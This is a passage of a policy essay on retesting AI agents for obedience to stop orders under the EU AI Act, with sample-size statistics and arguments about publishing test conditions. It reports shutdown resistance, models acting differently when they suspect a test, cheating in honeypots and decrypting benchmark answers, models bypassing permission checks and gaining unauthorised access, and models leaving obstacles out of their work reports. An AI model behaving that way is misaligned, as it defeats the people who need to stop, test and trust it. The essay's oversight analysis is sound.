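Measure 7.6 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate rule for developers of models with systemic risk. Signatories must update their Model Report, the safety file they give the EU's AI Office, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for considering the model's risks acceptable. The listed grounds include a material change in the model's capabilities or tendencies, for instance through further training or access to more tools, and a material change in how people use the model or integrate it into AI systems.

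A change in customers' scaffolds can therefore oblige the developer to retest an unchanged model. One retailer adding a sub-agent would not materially affect large-scale risk, but it might matter if thousands of customers began letting agents write to their own job queues. The developer would first have to learn of the change. The Code of Practice requires signatories to monitor a model after its release, and suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, talking with affected groups, and watching software repositories and public forums. These methods are unlikely to pick up a private purchasing system.

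When a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the developer must finish the new report and a full risk assessment before releasing the change, whether or not the model gets a new name. But the developer decides which changes are material, so it could skip the full assessment for a small update that made the model slightly worse at stopping. For their most capable models, signatories must also send the AI Office an updated report every six months, unless, for example, the model's capabilities and tendencies haven't changed. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at points they choose, such as after a set period or when the model gains new tools. As under the Blue Guide, they needn't repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that still apply.

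Each updated report contains a log of what changed and why, with a version number and a date. The retailer would find that log useful, but it goes to the AI Office.

The European Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its life, including any further training by its developer. A developer therefore can't avoid its duties by describing an update as an adjustment to an old product. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that developers must keep their documentation for builders up to date for as long as the model exists. This helps somewhat with silent updates, but a developer could comply by revising the documentation on the day of the change, when the retailer's orders were already running on the new version.

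A builder that modifies a model can become a model provider. According to the European Commission, this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The guidelines that set this threshold aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Few builders will come near the threshold. Take a model trained with 10²⁵ computing operations, the level above which the Act presumes systemic risk. A third of that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). If the model has 100 billion parameters and the retailer fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens of old purchase orders, the job takes about

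6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations,

which is more than 500,000 times too little. A new prompt, tool or sub-agent involves no training at all, so no scaffold change can ever reach the threshold.

Computing power is a reasonable sign that a model has gained new abilities, but a poor sign that it has become worse at stopping. In the shutdown experiments, a clearer instruction changed o4-mini's behaviour without any training. Sun and colleagues describe two other proposals for deciding when a modified model counts as new. Hacker and Holweg classify changes by type, treating system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and heavier fine-tuning, training on human feedback and jailbreaking as substantial. Pacchiardi and colleagues would measure how much the model's behaviour has changed, either directly or through easier-to-measure proxies.

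Sun and colleagues object that sorting changes into substantial and insubstantial only moves the uncertainty to the meaning of those words. For stop orders, measuring behaviour makes more sense, since that is what the retailer cares about. But a company must then run a test to decide whether full retesting is needed. It can work around this by running a short trial after each change, and a longer one if the first turns up anything strange.

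### Staying below the threshold on purpose

Whatever the threshold, companies will have reasons to stay under it. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates that making some AI systems comply with the EU AI Act could cost as much as €400,000. They predict that some deployers will steer a system with prompts rather than fine-tune it, because it is easier to argue that a prompt is not a substantial modification. This could happen even when both methods would have the same effect.

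They also expect providers to define a system's intended purpose narrowly, so that a customer that goes beyond it takes over the provider's duties. Together with Schnurr's point about the initial assessment, this suggests that a provider keen to avoid work would want a narrow purpose, so that customers are responsible for new uses, and a broad change plan, so that its own updates never require a new assessment.

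Yew and colleagues present these as hypotheses. The Act was too new for much evidence of avoidance, so they argue from precedents, such as a Chrysler car designed to count as a light truck under American environmental rules. Some preference for changing prompts over fine-tuning would also be good, because an engineer can read a prompt and restore the old one within a minute, whereas the effects of fine-tuning are harder to inspect. The danger is treating a change as small because it counts as small under the law. If the software company told its hiring agent to "complete every batch without fail", it would change a single line and use no training compute, but quite possibly make the agent harder to stop.

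### How many trials a retest takes

The law doesn't specify how large a retest should be but, as with the hiring agent, about 300 stop trials without a failure give 95% confidence that a new version's failure rate is below about 1%.

The retailer can't tell from that whether the new version is worse than the old one. A version that fails on one stop order in 1,000 has a 74% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, and a version that fails five times as often still has a 22% chance. Unequal results can also be due to chance. If two equally reliable versions each ran 300 trials and had four failures between them, all four would be the new version's about one time in 16.

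A proper comparison needs more trials. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two versions' failure rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time when the versions are equal, the retailer needs about this many trials of each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

For a rise from 1% to 3%, this gives about 765 trials per version, and a slightly more exact formula gives 768. The retailer should therefore plan on roughly 770 trials of each version to detect a tripling in how often its agents ignore a stop order.

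If the purchasing staff press stop 20 times a month, ordinary business will take more than three years to supply 770 trials. In a test copy of the system, 770 five-minute trials take about 64 hours, or less if several copies run in parallel. The harder work is resetting the dummy suppliers after every trial and investigating each failure. An engineering team that edits a prompt every week and runs 770 trials each time would need about 40,000 trials a year, and no retailer will run that many to test an agent that buys garden chairs.

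If the retailer knows from long records that the old version fails 1% of the time, it only needs to test the new one. It could run 300 trials and reject the new version if seven or more failed. This rule would wrongly reject an equally good version about 3% of the time and catch a rise in the failure rate to 3% about 80% of the time. The retailer would have to test both versions if the engineers had changed the prompts or the queue since collecting the records, because the old rate would then describe a different system.

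Small changes that add up are the hardest to detect. Suppose ten successive updates each raise the failure rate by 0.2 percentage points, taking it from 1% to 3%. The retailer would need about 43,000 trials of each version to detect the first increase, from 1% to 1.2%, so it will probably approve all ten updates if it compares each version only with the previous one. Comparing the tenth version with the original will usually reveal the problem with 770 trials of each, provided the retailer kept the original results or can still run the original version.

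The legal definition has the same weakness, since every update can be too small to count as substantial. Schnurr suggests periodically reviewing whether a series of minor updates adds up to a substantial modification, but warns that the extra burden might outweigh the benefit. For stop tests, there is a statistical case for such a review, because comparing the system with the original version once a year takes far less testing than carefully comparing each of ten updates with the version before it, and is more likely to detect gradual drift.

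A short regression test, which repeats a small fixed set of trials after each change, serves a different purpose. Thirty presses of the stop button have about a 96% chance of revealing any fault that occurs at least 10% of the time:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96.

Thirty presses are too few to reliably detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 3%. A version with a 3% failure rate would fail at least once in 60% of such tests, and a version with a 1% rate would do so in 26%, so a single failure wouldn't reliably distinguish them.

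Short tests suit most of the changes that builders make, because scaffold faults tend to be frequent. Model faults tend to be rare, so changes to the model are better suited to long comparisons, which the developer can run once for all its customers. Testing in three common scaffolds would take 2,310 trials of the new version, and another 2,310 of the old version if the developer had no suitable results for it. If the new version did clearly worse in all three, that would be a useful warning even for a retailer whose own failure rate differs.

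The retailer can also make itself less dependent on the model by putting an independent cut-off on the supplier log-ins. If the cut-off works 99% of the time, a rise in the agents' failure rate from 1% to 3% raises the overall failure rate only from 0.01% to 0.03%. The cut-off doesn't change when the developer releases a new model, so its old test remains valid. It needs retesting when someone gives an agent another log-in, but this is easily overlooked because adding a log-in feels like an administrative chore.

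### Version pinning and notice

These tests are of little use if the model changes while they run. Version pinning lets a customer choose one fixed version of a model, which the developer keeps serving until the customer switches or the developer retires it. The retailer can then choose when to update, instead of having the model change without notice, and can compare the new version with the old one.

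Pinning has drawbacks, though. Developers must keep old versions running, and customers who stay on an old version keep its faults. If a developer found that one version ignored stop orders passed on by another agent, and fixed this in the next, the most cautious customers might be the last to benefit. The developer could also change a filter on its servers without changing the version name or the model's weights, and the purchasing agent might then respond differently to a stop order. For testing, a pinning promise should therefore cover the developer's filters and settings too, or at least commit the developer to announcing changes to them.

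The notice period has to give the retailer time to set up the test copy, run the trials, investigate the failures, and perhaps change a prompt and start again. The trials might take three days and the rest several weeks. A provider of a high-risk system may also need to complete a new conformity assessment before it switches, and if the new version fails its stop tests, the provider has to find a different model. Sixty days would be ample for the retailer but barely enough for the hiring agent's provider.

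Developers' published terms already provided some of this in 2025. Anthropic gave model versions dated names and promised in its documentation at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Google offered fixed versions of its Gemini models alongside names ending in "latest", and promised two weeks' notice by email before moving such a name to a new version. Those terms may have changed since, and neither promise was about corrigibility. The retailer can learn from a retirement notice when it must move, but not whether the next version handles stop orders differently.

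Some developers also give selected business customers a private preview of a new version, as Schnurr describes. A software company that supplies three hundred retailers could use the preview to run its stop tests before the general release. A single retailer is less likely to be invited, but it could ask its supplier to pin the version and pass on the developer's notices. This takes the supplier little effort and may be the most useful term a small customer can negotiate.

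A developer that finds a dangerous flaw should be exempt from the 60-day wait. It could correct the flaw at once, tell customers the same day, and keep the old version available only for testing, so that customers could check whether the correction had affected anything else.

### Retesting the purchasing agent

The AI Act requires none of the retailer's tests below. Who does what depends on who can see each change and what a given number of trials can detect. In each short test, someone presses stop 30 times at different points in an order, with all the agents and the queue connected to dummy suppliers.

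| Change | Who retests | Which tests |
|---|---|---|
| Developer releases a new model version | Developer, before release; retailer's engineers, before they switch | Developer: about 770 stop trials in each of several common scaffolds, compared with the old version. Engineers: the short test |
| Developer updates the model behind the same name | Developer, before the update; retailer's engineers, as soon as they learn of it | The same; the engineers also pin a version if they can |
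| Engineers add a tool or a fifth sub-agent | Retailer's engineers | The short test, with the new part active at each press; a check on whether it can write to the queue |
| Engineers edit a system prompt | Retailer's engineers | The short test if the edit concerns goals, stopping or passing on orders; otherwise a few presses |
| Purchasing staff obtain a higher spending limit or a new supplier log-in | Retailer's engineers, with the purchasing staff | A check that the cut-off cancels every log-in; one halted order with each new supplier |
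| Engineers replace the queue or the cut-off | Retailer's engineers | Stops during an order and while the queue is recovering a task; 300 trials if the retailer relies on a failure rate below 1% |
| Developer replaces a filter or another safeguard | Developer, before the change; retailer's engineers, after notice | Developer: stop trials with the old and new safeguards. Engineers: the short test |
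| A supplier changes its cancellation terms | Purchasing staff | One halted order with that supplier, checked against its records |
| No change that anyone knows of | Retailer's engineers | The short test every month; once a year, a full comparison with the original results |

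## Should developers publish the conditions behind their corrigibility claims?

The retailer can find a common fault by pressing stop 30 times, but for a rare one it depends on the developer's figures. Suppose the developer publishes only one sentence about this on its website: "The model accepts shutdown." The claim could be based on a chat in which someone politely asked the model to stop, or on 3,000 interrupted jobs in a system much like the retailer's. The retailer can't tell which, so it doesn't know whether the claim applies to its purchasing agent.

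### What a bare claim leaves out

A builder needs to know the exact model version tested and its safeguards, and a product name may not identify either. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Safeguards can distort a stop test, because a filter that blocks a request may also end the run. If the developer counted every ended run as a successful stop, the model's score would include runs that the filter ended.

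The wording of the prompts can matter as much as the version. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes running two versions of Fable in a honeypot, a test environment that tempts a model to cheat. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs and Fable 5.1 in 57%. When peralice added one line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate fell to 7% and Fable 5.1's only to 53%. The added line therefore reduced the newer version's cheating rate from three-fifths of the older version's to about an eighth. The experiment took a couple of days, peralice calls it very tentative, and it tested cheating rather than stopping. But a developer that only summarised its prompts could easily leave out such a line without readers knowing. The disclosure should also show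 where each instruction appeared, since models in the shutdown experiments obeyed the same sentence less often in the system prompt than in the user's message.

The tools, permissions and number of agents in a test determine what the model had a chance to do wrong. A model that can't write to a queue can't put its own task back in the queue, so its clean record isn't evidence of how it would behave in a system where it has write access.

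The number of trials limits any claim of perfection. At 95% confidence, 30 trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 9%, while 3,000 such trials rule out rates above about 0.1%.

Scoring is easy to get wrong when the scorer relies on the agent's own account. In a wider set of tests, peralice at first suspected the automatic graders of flagging honest runs as cheating, because Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions were so plausible, but then found that the numbers in those descriptions differed from the ones in its code. A developer that scores a stop by reading the agent's last message could make the same mistake if the message is "All orders cancelled" but some orders are still open.

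Developers should also disclose how often the model showed signs of suspecting a test, and an average over many kinds of test isn't enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural suite, Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, privately considered that it might be in a test. The rate spiked in shutdown-resistance scenarios, among others. To assess a claim about stopping, the builder therefore needs the rate from the stop trials themselves.

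Even a full list of conditions can be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The prompts stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. It later searched about 481 million. Before those searches, an honest disclosure would have wrongly listed "no internet access" as a condition. Developers should therefore test the conditions they list. For example, if a developer believes that its test agents can't write to the queue, someone should log in as one of them and try to write to it.

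### A disclosure for the purchasing agent's model

The developer of the retailer's model could fit all this on a page. The figures below are invented.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Claim | After a stop order, every agent stopped in 98.0% to 99.9% of trials, depending on the test system |
| Version | Model M 4.1, snapshot of 2 November 2026, default settings |
| Prompts | The system prompt puts a stop order before any unfinished task (exact wording attached). The stop order arrives in a user message; in half the trials with several agents, one agent passes it on |
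| Tools and permissions | Order form, supplier email, job queue. Agents can write to the queue only in system C |
| Agents | System A: one. Systems B and C: five |
| Safeguards | The filters that customers get. No outside cut-off. Runs ended by a filter don't count |
| Trials and failures | A: 3 failures in 3,000. B: 24 in 3,000. C: 60 in 3,000 |
| Scoring | Any order, supplier message or new task after the stop counts as a failure, except a cancellation. A program reads the tool logs, not the agents' reports |
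| Choice of scenarios | Fixed before the first trial. One earlier prompt, which produced more failures, appears in the attachment with its results |
| Suspicion of a test | In system C, the reasoning mentioned a possible test in 600 trials, with 3 failures. The other 2,400 had 57 |
| Checks on the conditions | Staff tried to write to the queue and reach the internet from each test system |
| Not tested | Queues that restart interrupted work, jobs longer than four hours, real suppliers |

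The retailer's agents can write to their queue, so the retailer should start from the results for system C, where 2% of stops failed. The failure rate in trials where the model's output showed no suspicion, 57 in 2,400 or about 2.4%, is probably a better guide. At that rate, staff who press stop 20 times a month should expect roughly one failure every two months. Removing the agents' permission to write to the queue would make the system more like system B, where 0.8% of stops failed.

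If the developer had published only the result for system A, the figure would have been accurate for that system but 24 times too low for the retailer. The row on what the developer didn't test is equally useful, because the retailer's engineers can see from it that they should begin with the restart rule.

### What developers publish now

System cards, the safety reports that developers issue with new models, already contain some of these items. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results for the final snapshots unless it notes otherwise, and each section names the configuration tested. The version is therefore well documented, but the safeguards are described less clearly. Anthropic says in one place that Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards" and in another that it has none.

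OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) divides its alignment chapter into tests of whether the model respects warnings and reviews, deceives users or communicates with other agents without permission. No heading in that chapter, or in the alignment chapter for Mythos 5.1, mentions shutdown. A developer may still run stop tests as part of a larger suite, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but a builder can't use the result unless the developer reports it separately.

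The closest thing to corrigibility in the summary of the Mythos 5.1 card comes from real use inside the company. Anthropic's monitoring caught the model working around broken permission checks, and in very rare cases launching sub-agents with those checks disabled. All these cases together made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That sounds negligible, but a completion is a single response and a long job contains many. If a job took 200 completions, and each had an independent 0.01% chance of such a case, then

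1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02,

so about one job in 50 would contain one. The real figure is probably lower, both because 0.01% is an upper limit and because such cases may cluster in a few jobs. Without knowing how many jobs the monitoring covered, a builder can't do better than this.

OpenAI is fairly clear about which safeguards were active when it tested GPT-6 Astra. It ran its main safety benchmarks and jailbreak tests without the safeguards it uses in production, but ran its tests for users under 18 with the relevant protections. It warns that its difficult benchmark cases don't represent ordinary use, and that readers shouldn't directly compare most scores with those in earlier cards.

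Some conditions reached readers late. Six days after publication, OpenAI clarified which alignment tests it had built after training the model and how the honeypot test related to training. Builders need to know this because a model trained on something similar to a test may pass it without behaving as well elsewhere. OpenAI added at the same time that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. It later replaced some health scores after finding a misconfiguration. Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after release because several figures were labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". Both companies recorded these corrections in public change logs. A builder that downloads a card on the first day should check the log before relying on the card.

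For the newest models, the clearest gap concerns whether they suspect they are being tested. Mythos 5.2's card has sections on sandbox escapes and on goal-guarding, in which a model tries to protect its goals from change, according to the section-by-section commentary in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The card also includes a measure of test awareness, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines closely. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of being tested was connected to something it chose to do. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

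In cheema's view, the card is unclear about how common awareness was and gives little or no estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour. The second omission is more serious for a builder, because awareness can make a failure rate too high or too low. Splitting the failures by suspicion, as in the invented disclosure, would at least show the direction of the error.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), its headline findings include that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, and that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness. The first finding affects how to score a stop test, because an agent that fails to reach a supplier and leaves this out of its report will look as if it cancelled the order.

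Google's record on timing has been poor. Fortune (2025) reported that the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, although it had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. When the card came out, an expert quoted by Fortune criticised it as thin and pointed out that Google didn't report results for fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the original. Google DeepMind now puts full results in separate safety reports and summaries in its model cards. The most useful account of how a Gemini model responds to shutdown is still the company's own research write-up of an experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It gave the number of runs, the scoring rule and the effect of each change in wording, but a builder reading only the model card wouldn't have found it.

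The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has compared what companies disclose. Its *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes Anthropic's biological and chemical tests as having a "high level of detail" and Google DeepMind's as having a moderate level, and reports that DeepSeek had published none. A later comparison by the institute looked at how eight developers reported their methods for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as scaffolding, tools, prompts and repeated attempts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported some of these methods, while Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud were marked "Not Mentioned".

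The three companies that did report their test conditions gave uneven detail. OpenAI mentioned scaffolding, prompting and special training without specifying which tests used them. Google DeepMind gave more detail, including the scaffold and 50 retries, for its deceptive-alignment tests, which look for a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims. Those tests are closer to corrigibility than biology questions are. Both comparisons cover models from 2025, and neither measured disclosure about stopping, but they show that some companies can report conditions and that others don't.

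### What the law requires them to disclose

Regulators receive far more information than the public. Under Measure 7.3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a developer of a model with systemic risk describes to the EU's AI Office how it ran and scored its evaluations, and supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. From five samples, an official could see what a trial looked like and notice, for example, that the stop order was unrealistically polite, but the samples would probably miss rare failures. If the model ignored one stop order in 1,000, five random trials would have about a 0.5% chance of including a failure.

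Under Measure 10.2, the developer publishes only a summary of its safety framework and model report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would weaken its safeguards. So a developer could satisfy the measure with a paragraph stating that it had assessed loss of control and found the risk acceptable. EU law protects the confidentiality of what the AI Office receives, so the office can't simply pass the full report to the retailer.

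Builders, who come between developers and deployers, get documentation under Article 53 of the AI Act, but it needn't include test results, let alone how the tests were scored or whether the model suspected it was being tested. In a recital, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has signatories recognise that cooperating with builders is important and may involve agreements to share information about systemic risk. This is weaker than a commitment, and such agreements might not cover a purchasing agent that won't stop when told to, because that isn't a systemic risk.

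California's SB 53 gives the public somewhat more information. A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of material it removed and why. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act follows it closely. Neither law specifies which conditions a developer must report for a stop test. A misleading claim about ordinary stop orders would fall outside the rule on catastrophic risk, though general consumer law might cover it.

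### Reasons to publish

The dispute over shutdown resistance is the strongest evidence for publishing these conditions. Because Palisade Research described its environment and prompts, others could rebuild or rerun the experiment, and the two sides narrowed their disagreement to how much clearer wording helps. If Palisade had published only its highest rate of shutdown resistance, and Google only a statement that Gemini accepts shutdown, nobody could have reconciled the two claims, even if both were true.

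Published conditions also make it harder to choose a flattering result. Suppose that a model fails on 2% of stop orders whatever the prompt, and its developer tries ten prompts with 100 trials each. The chance that at least one prompt produces no failures is

1 − (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰)¹⁰ ≈ 0.76.

Three times out of four, then, the developer could truthfully report a prompt with no failures in 100 trials. This could happen without any intent to deceive, since engineers normally keep the prompt that worked best. Reporting the other nine prompts would reveal the problem, as would running new trials with the chosen one.

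Developers can also choose thresholds after seeing the results. Mowshowitz complains that the numbers from Anthropic's biological tests of Mythos 5.2 are rising, but it is unclear what number would have triggered stricter safeguards. A 98% stop rate has the same weakness unless the developer announced beforehand that, for instance, a rate below 97% would delay the release.

A duty to explain claims could discourage companies from making them. A developer that publishes no stop rate has no conditions to disclose, and five of the eight companies in the Future of Life Institute's comparison already reported nothing about their methods. Any such duty should therefore apply whenever a company releases a model for use in agents. A developer that hadn't tested stopping would then have to write "not tested" in the results row, and a retailer could at least compare that with a rival's figures.

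### Reasons to withhold

Publishing a test can make later results unreliable. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the benchmark's answers leak through academic papers, blog posts and software sites, so a model taking the test can come across them in its search results. Anthropic also found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

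The danger of publishing stop-test scenarios is that future models could recognize them. The expected answer is already obvious, because any model can guess that the tester wants it to stop. But if the developer published all 3,000 scenarios, a future model might learn from its training data that a retailer with a dummy garden-furniture supplier and an urgent stop order is part of a safety test. The scenarios would then measure how the model behaves when it knows it is being tested. The effect of peralice's single added line suggests that this could change the results a great deal, at least for some models.

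This objection applies much more to the scenarios than to the conditions. Knowing that a developer ran 3,000 trials with five agents and a writable queue would do little to help a model recognise a test, since thousands of real businesses might use the same setup.

The argument from misuse is weaker than it appears, because someone who wants an agent that never stops doesn't need a disclosure and can build one without a stop button. The more realistic attacker wants to interfere with somebody else's agent. If a developer reported that its model reliably obeys stop orders relayed by another agent without checking who sent them, a competitor might forge such orders to halt the retailer's purchasing. The developer could tell its customers about that weakness first and publish it after they had time to add a check, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

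Developers also have trade secrets to protect. A competitor could copy a test environment that took months to build. But the retailer only needs to know that agents could write to the queue, which reveals almost nothing about how the developer built the queue. Exact prompts are a harder case, because they may reveal how the developer gets the best behaviour out of its model. But if a particular wording of the stop instruction makes the model stop more reliably, every customer should have it.

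Publishing the conditions of a stop test costs little because the developer that ran it already knows them and can write them down in a day. Running the test in three scaffolds instead of one costs more, and so does checking that the conditions were as intended, as Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts shows. Legal exposure may deter companies more than these costs. A court could later find any precise statement false, whereas "the model accepts shutdown" is vague enough to defend. A rule could reduce that fear by protecting developers that promptly correct honest mistakes in a public change log. SB 53 already exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

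Publication could also give builders too much confidence. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that testing before release can't be the main means of control for models like Mythos, and that more weight should go to staged release, live monitoring and incident handling. A careful page of figures could add to the complacency that Teichmann warns about. That risk is a good reason to include the row on what the developer didn't test, rather than to withhold the figures from the retailer.

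### Publishing the conditions but not the test items

Most of the risk of publishing comes from the scenarios and most of the benefit from the conditions, so a developer could publish the conditions and keep the scenarios secret. But a scenario's wording is itself a condition, and a single line may change the result severalfold. The developer could therefore publish word for word whatever stays the same in every trial, such as the system prompt and the stop instruction, along with a few sample scenarios. It would keep the other scenarios secret until it replaced them, and then publish them.

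The developer could also use the published samples to measure the damage from publishing them. OpenAI does something similar in its jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra. It took half of the hostile prompts from an attacking model that it hadn't used to generate training data, to see how well Astra's resistance carries over to new attacks. For stop orders, the developer could run each new model on 1,500 old, public scenarios and 1,500 secret ones of similar difficulty. If the model failed on 0.3% of the public scenarios and 2% of the secret ones, it had probably learned to recognise the public set, and builders should use the 2% figure. Outsiders would still have to trust the developer's account of the secret scenarios or send someone to inspect them.

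Anthropic has let outsiders review confidential material while keeping control over what they could publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of an internal report for the evaluator METR. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions. They describe the work as relatively lightweight because they saw only the internal report, and they expect different terms in future. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) with redactions and a section on their scope.

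The published review deserves some trust because it openly discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed it and didn't. Vetoes still weaken outside review in general, because the public never sees the reviews that companies block and can't count them. Reviewers who work only from a report also can't tell whether the test conditions were as described. In Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, a reviewer would have needed the transcripts to find that "no internet access" was false. For a stop claim, an outside reviewer should see the tool logs from a random sample of trials and be free to publish findings, but not the scenarios themselves, without the developer's consent.

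As another compromise, developers could disclose the conditions to customers under a confidentiality agreement. This suits weaknesses that a saboteur could exploit, but it is a poor substitute for publication. Each of three hundred retailers would have to sign an agreement before learning whether the model suited it, and none could compare notes with the others or ask an independent researcher to repeat the test. A small firm choosing between two models needs the basic page before it becomes a customer.

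The best arrangement seems to be a more open version of Schnurr's graded channels. Developers would publish the page of conditions, warn customers in advance about exploitable weaknesses, and reserve only the secret scenarios and full logs for the AI Office or an outside tester. The case for this is strongest for stop tests, because their conditions reveal little that could be misused but strongly affect the results. It is weaker for tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, where even the choice of tools might reveal something useful to an attacker.

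### Whether builders should publish too

The developer's page can't show whether a finished product stops. Only the software company can report whether its button halts all five agents, how long that takes, and what happens to work already in the queue. If it sells the purchasing agent to three hundred retailers, it has much the same reasons to publish as the developer does, and its disclosure could be shorter because it covers one system. The company should name the model version and the edition of the developer's disclosure that it relied on, so that customers can see when either is out of date.

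A retailer that built its agent for its own use has less reason to publish its test results, because its customers don't depend on the stop button. Publishing them might also help a dishonest supplier. If the supplier learned that the cut-off cancels log-ins but leaves email working, it could start accepting the agent's orders by email. The retailer should share the results only with its staff, its insurer and, if a stop fails because of the model, the developer.

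The case for publishing is stronger when an agent can harm people who never agreed to use it. An employer's rejected applicants and the maintainer of a public software project, for example, have no contract that lets them ask for test results. For such an agent, the builder could publish the failure rate, the time to a complete halt and a contact for reporting an agent that won't stop, while keeping the details of its controls private.

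All these pages would be more useful in a common format. If the software company and a few dozen other builders reported their stop tests under the same headings as the developer, a researcher could estimate how much the rates vary across systems that use the same model. That would supply part of the experiment that no single company can run. Builders with good results would probably be the ones to volunteer, so the researcher would still have to persuade some of the others to report theirs.
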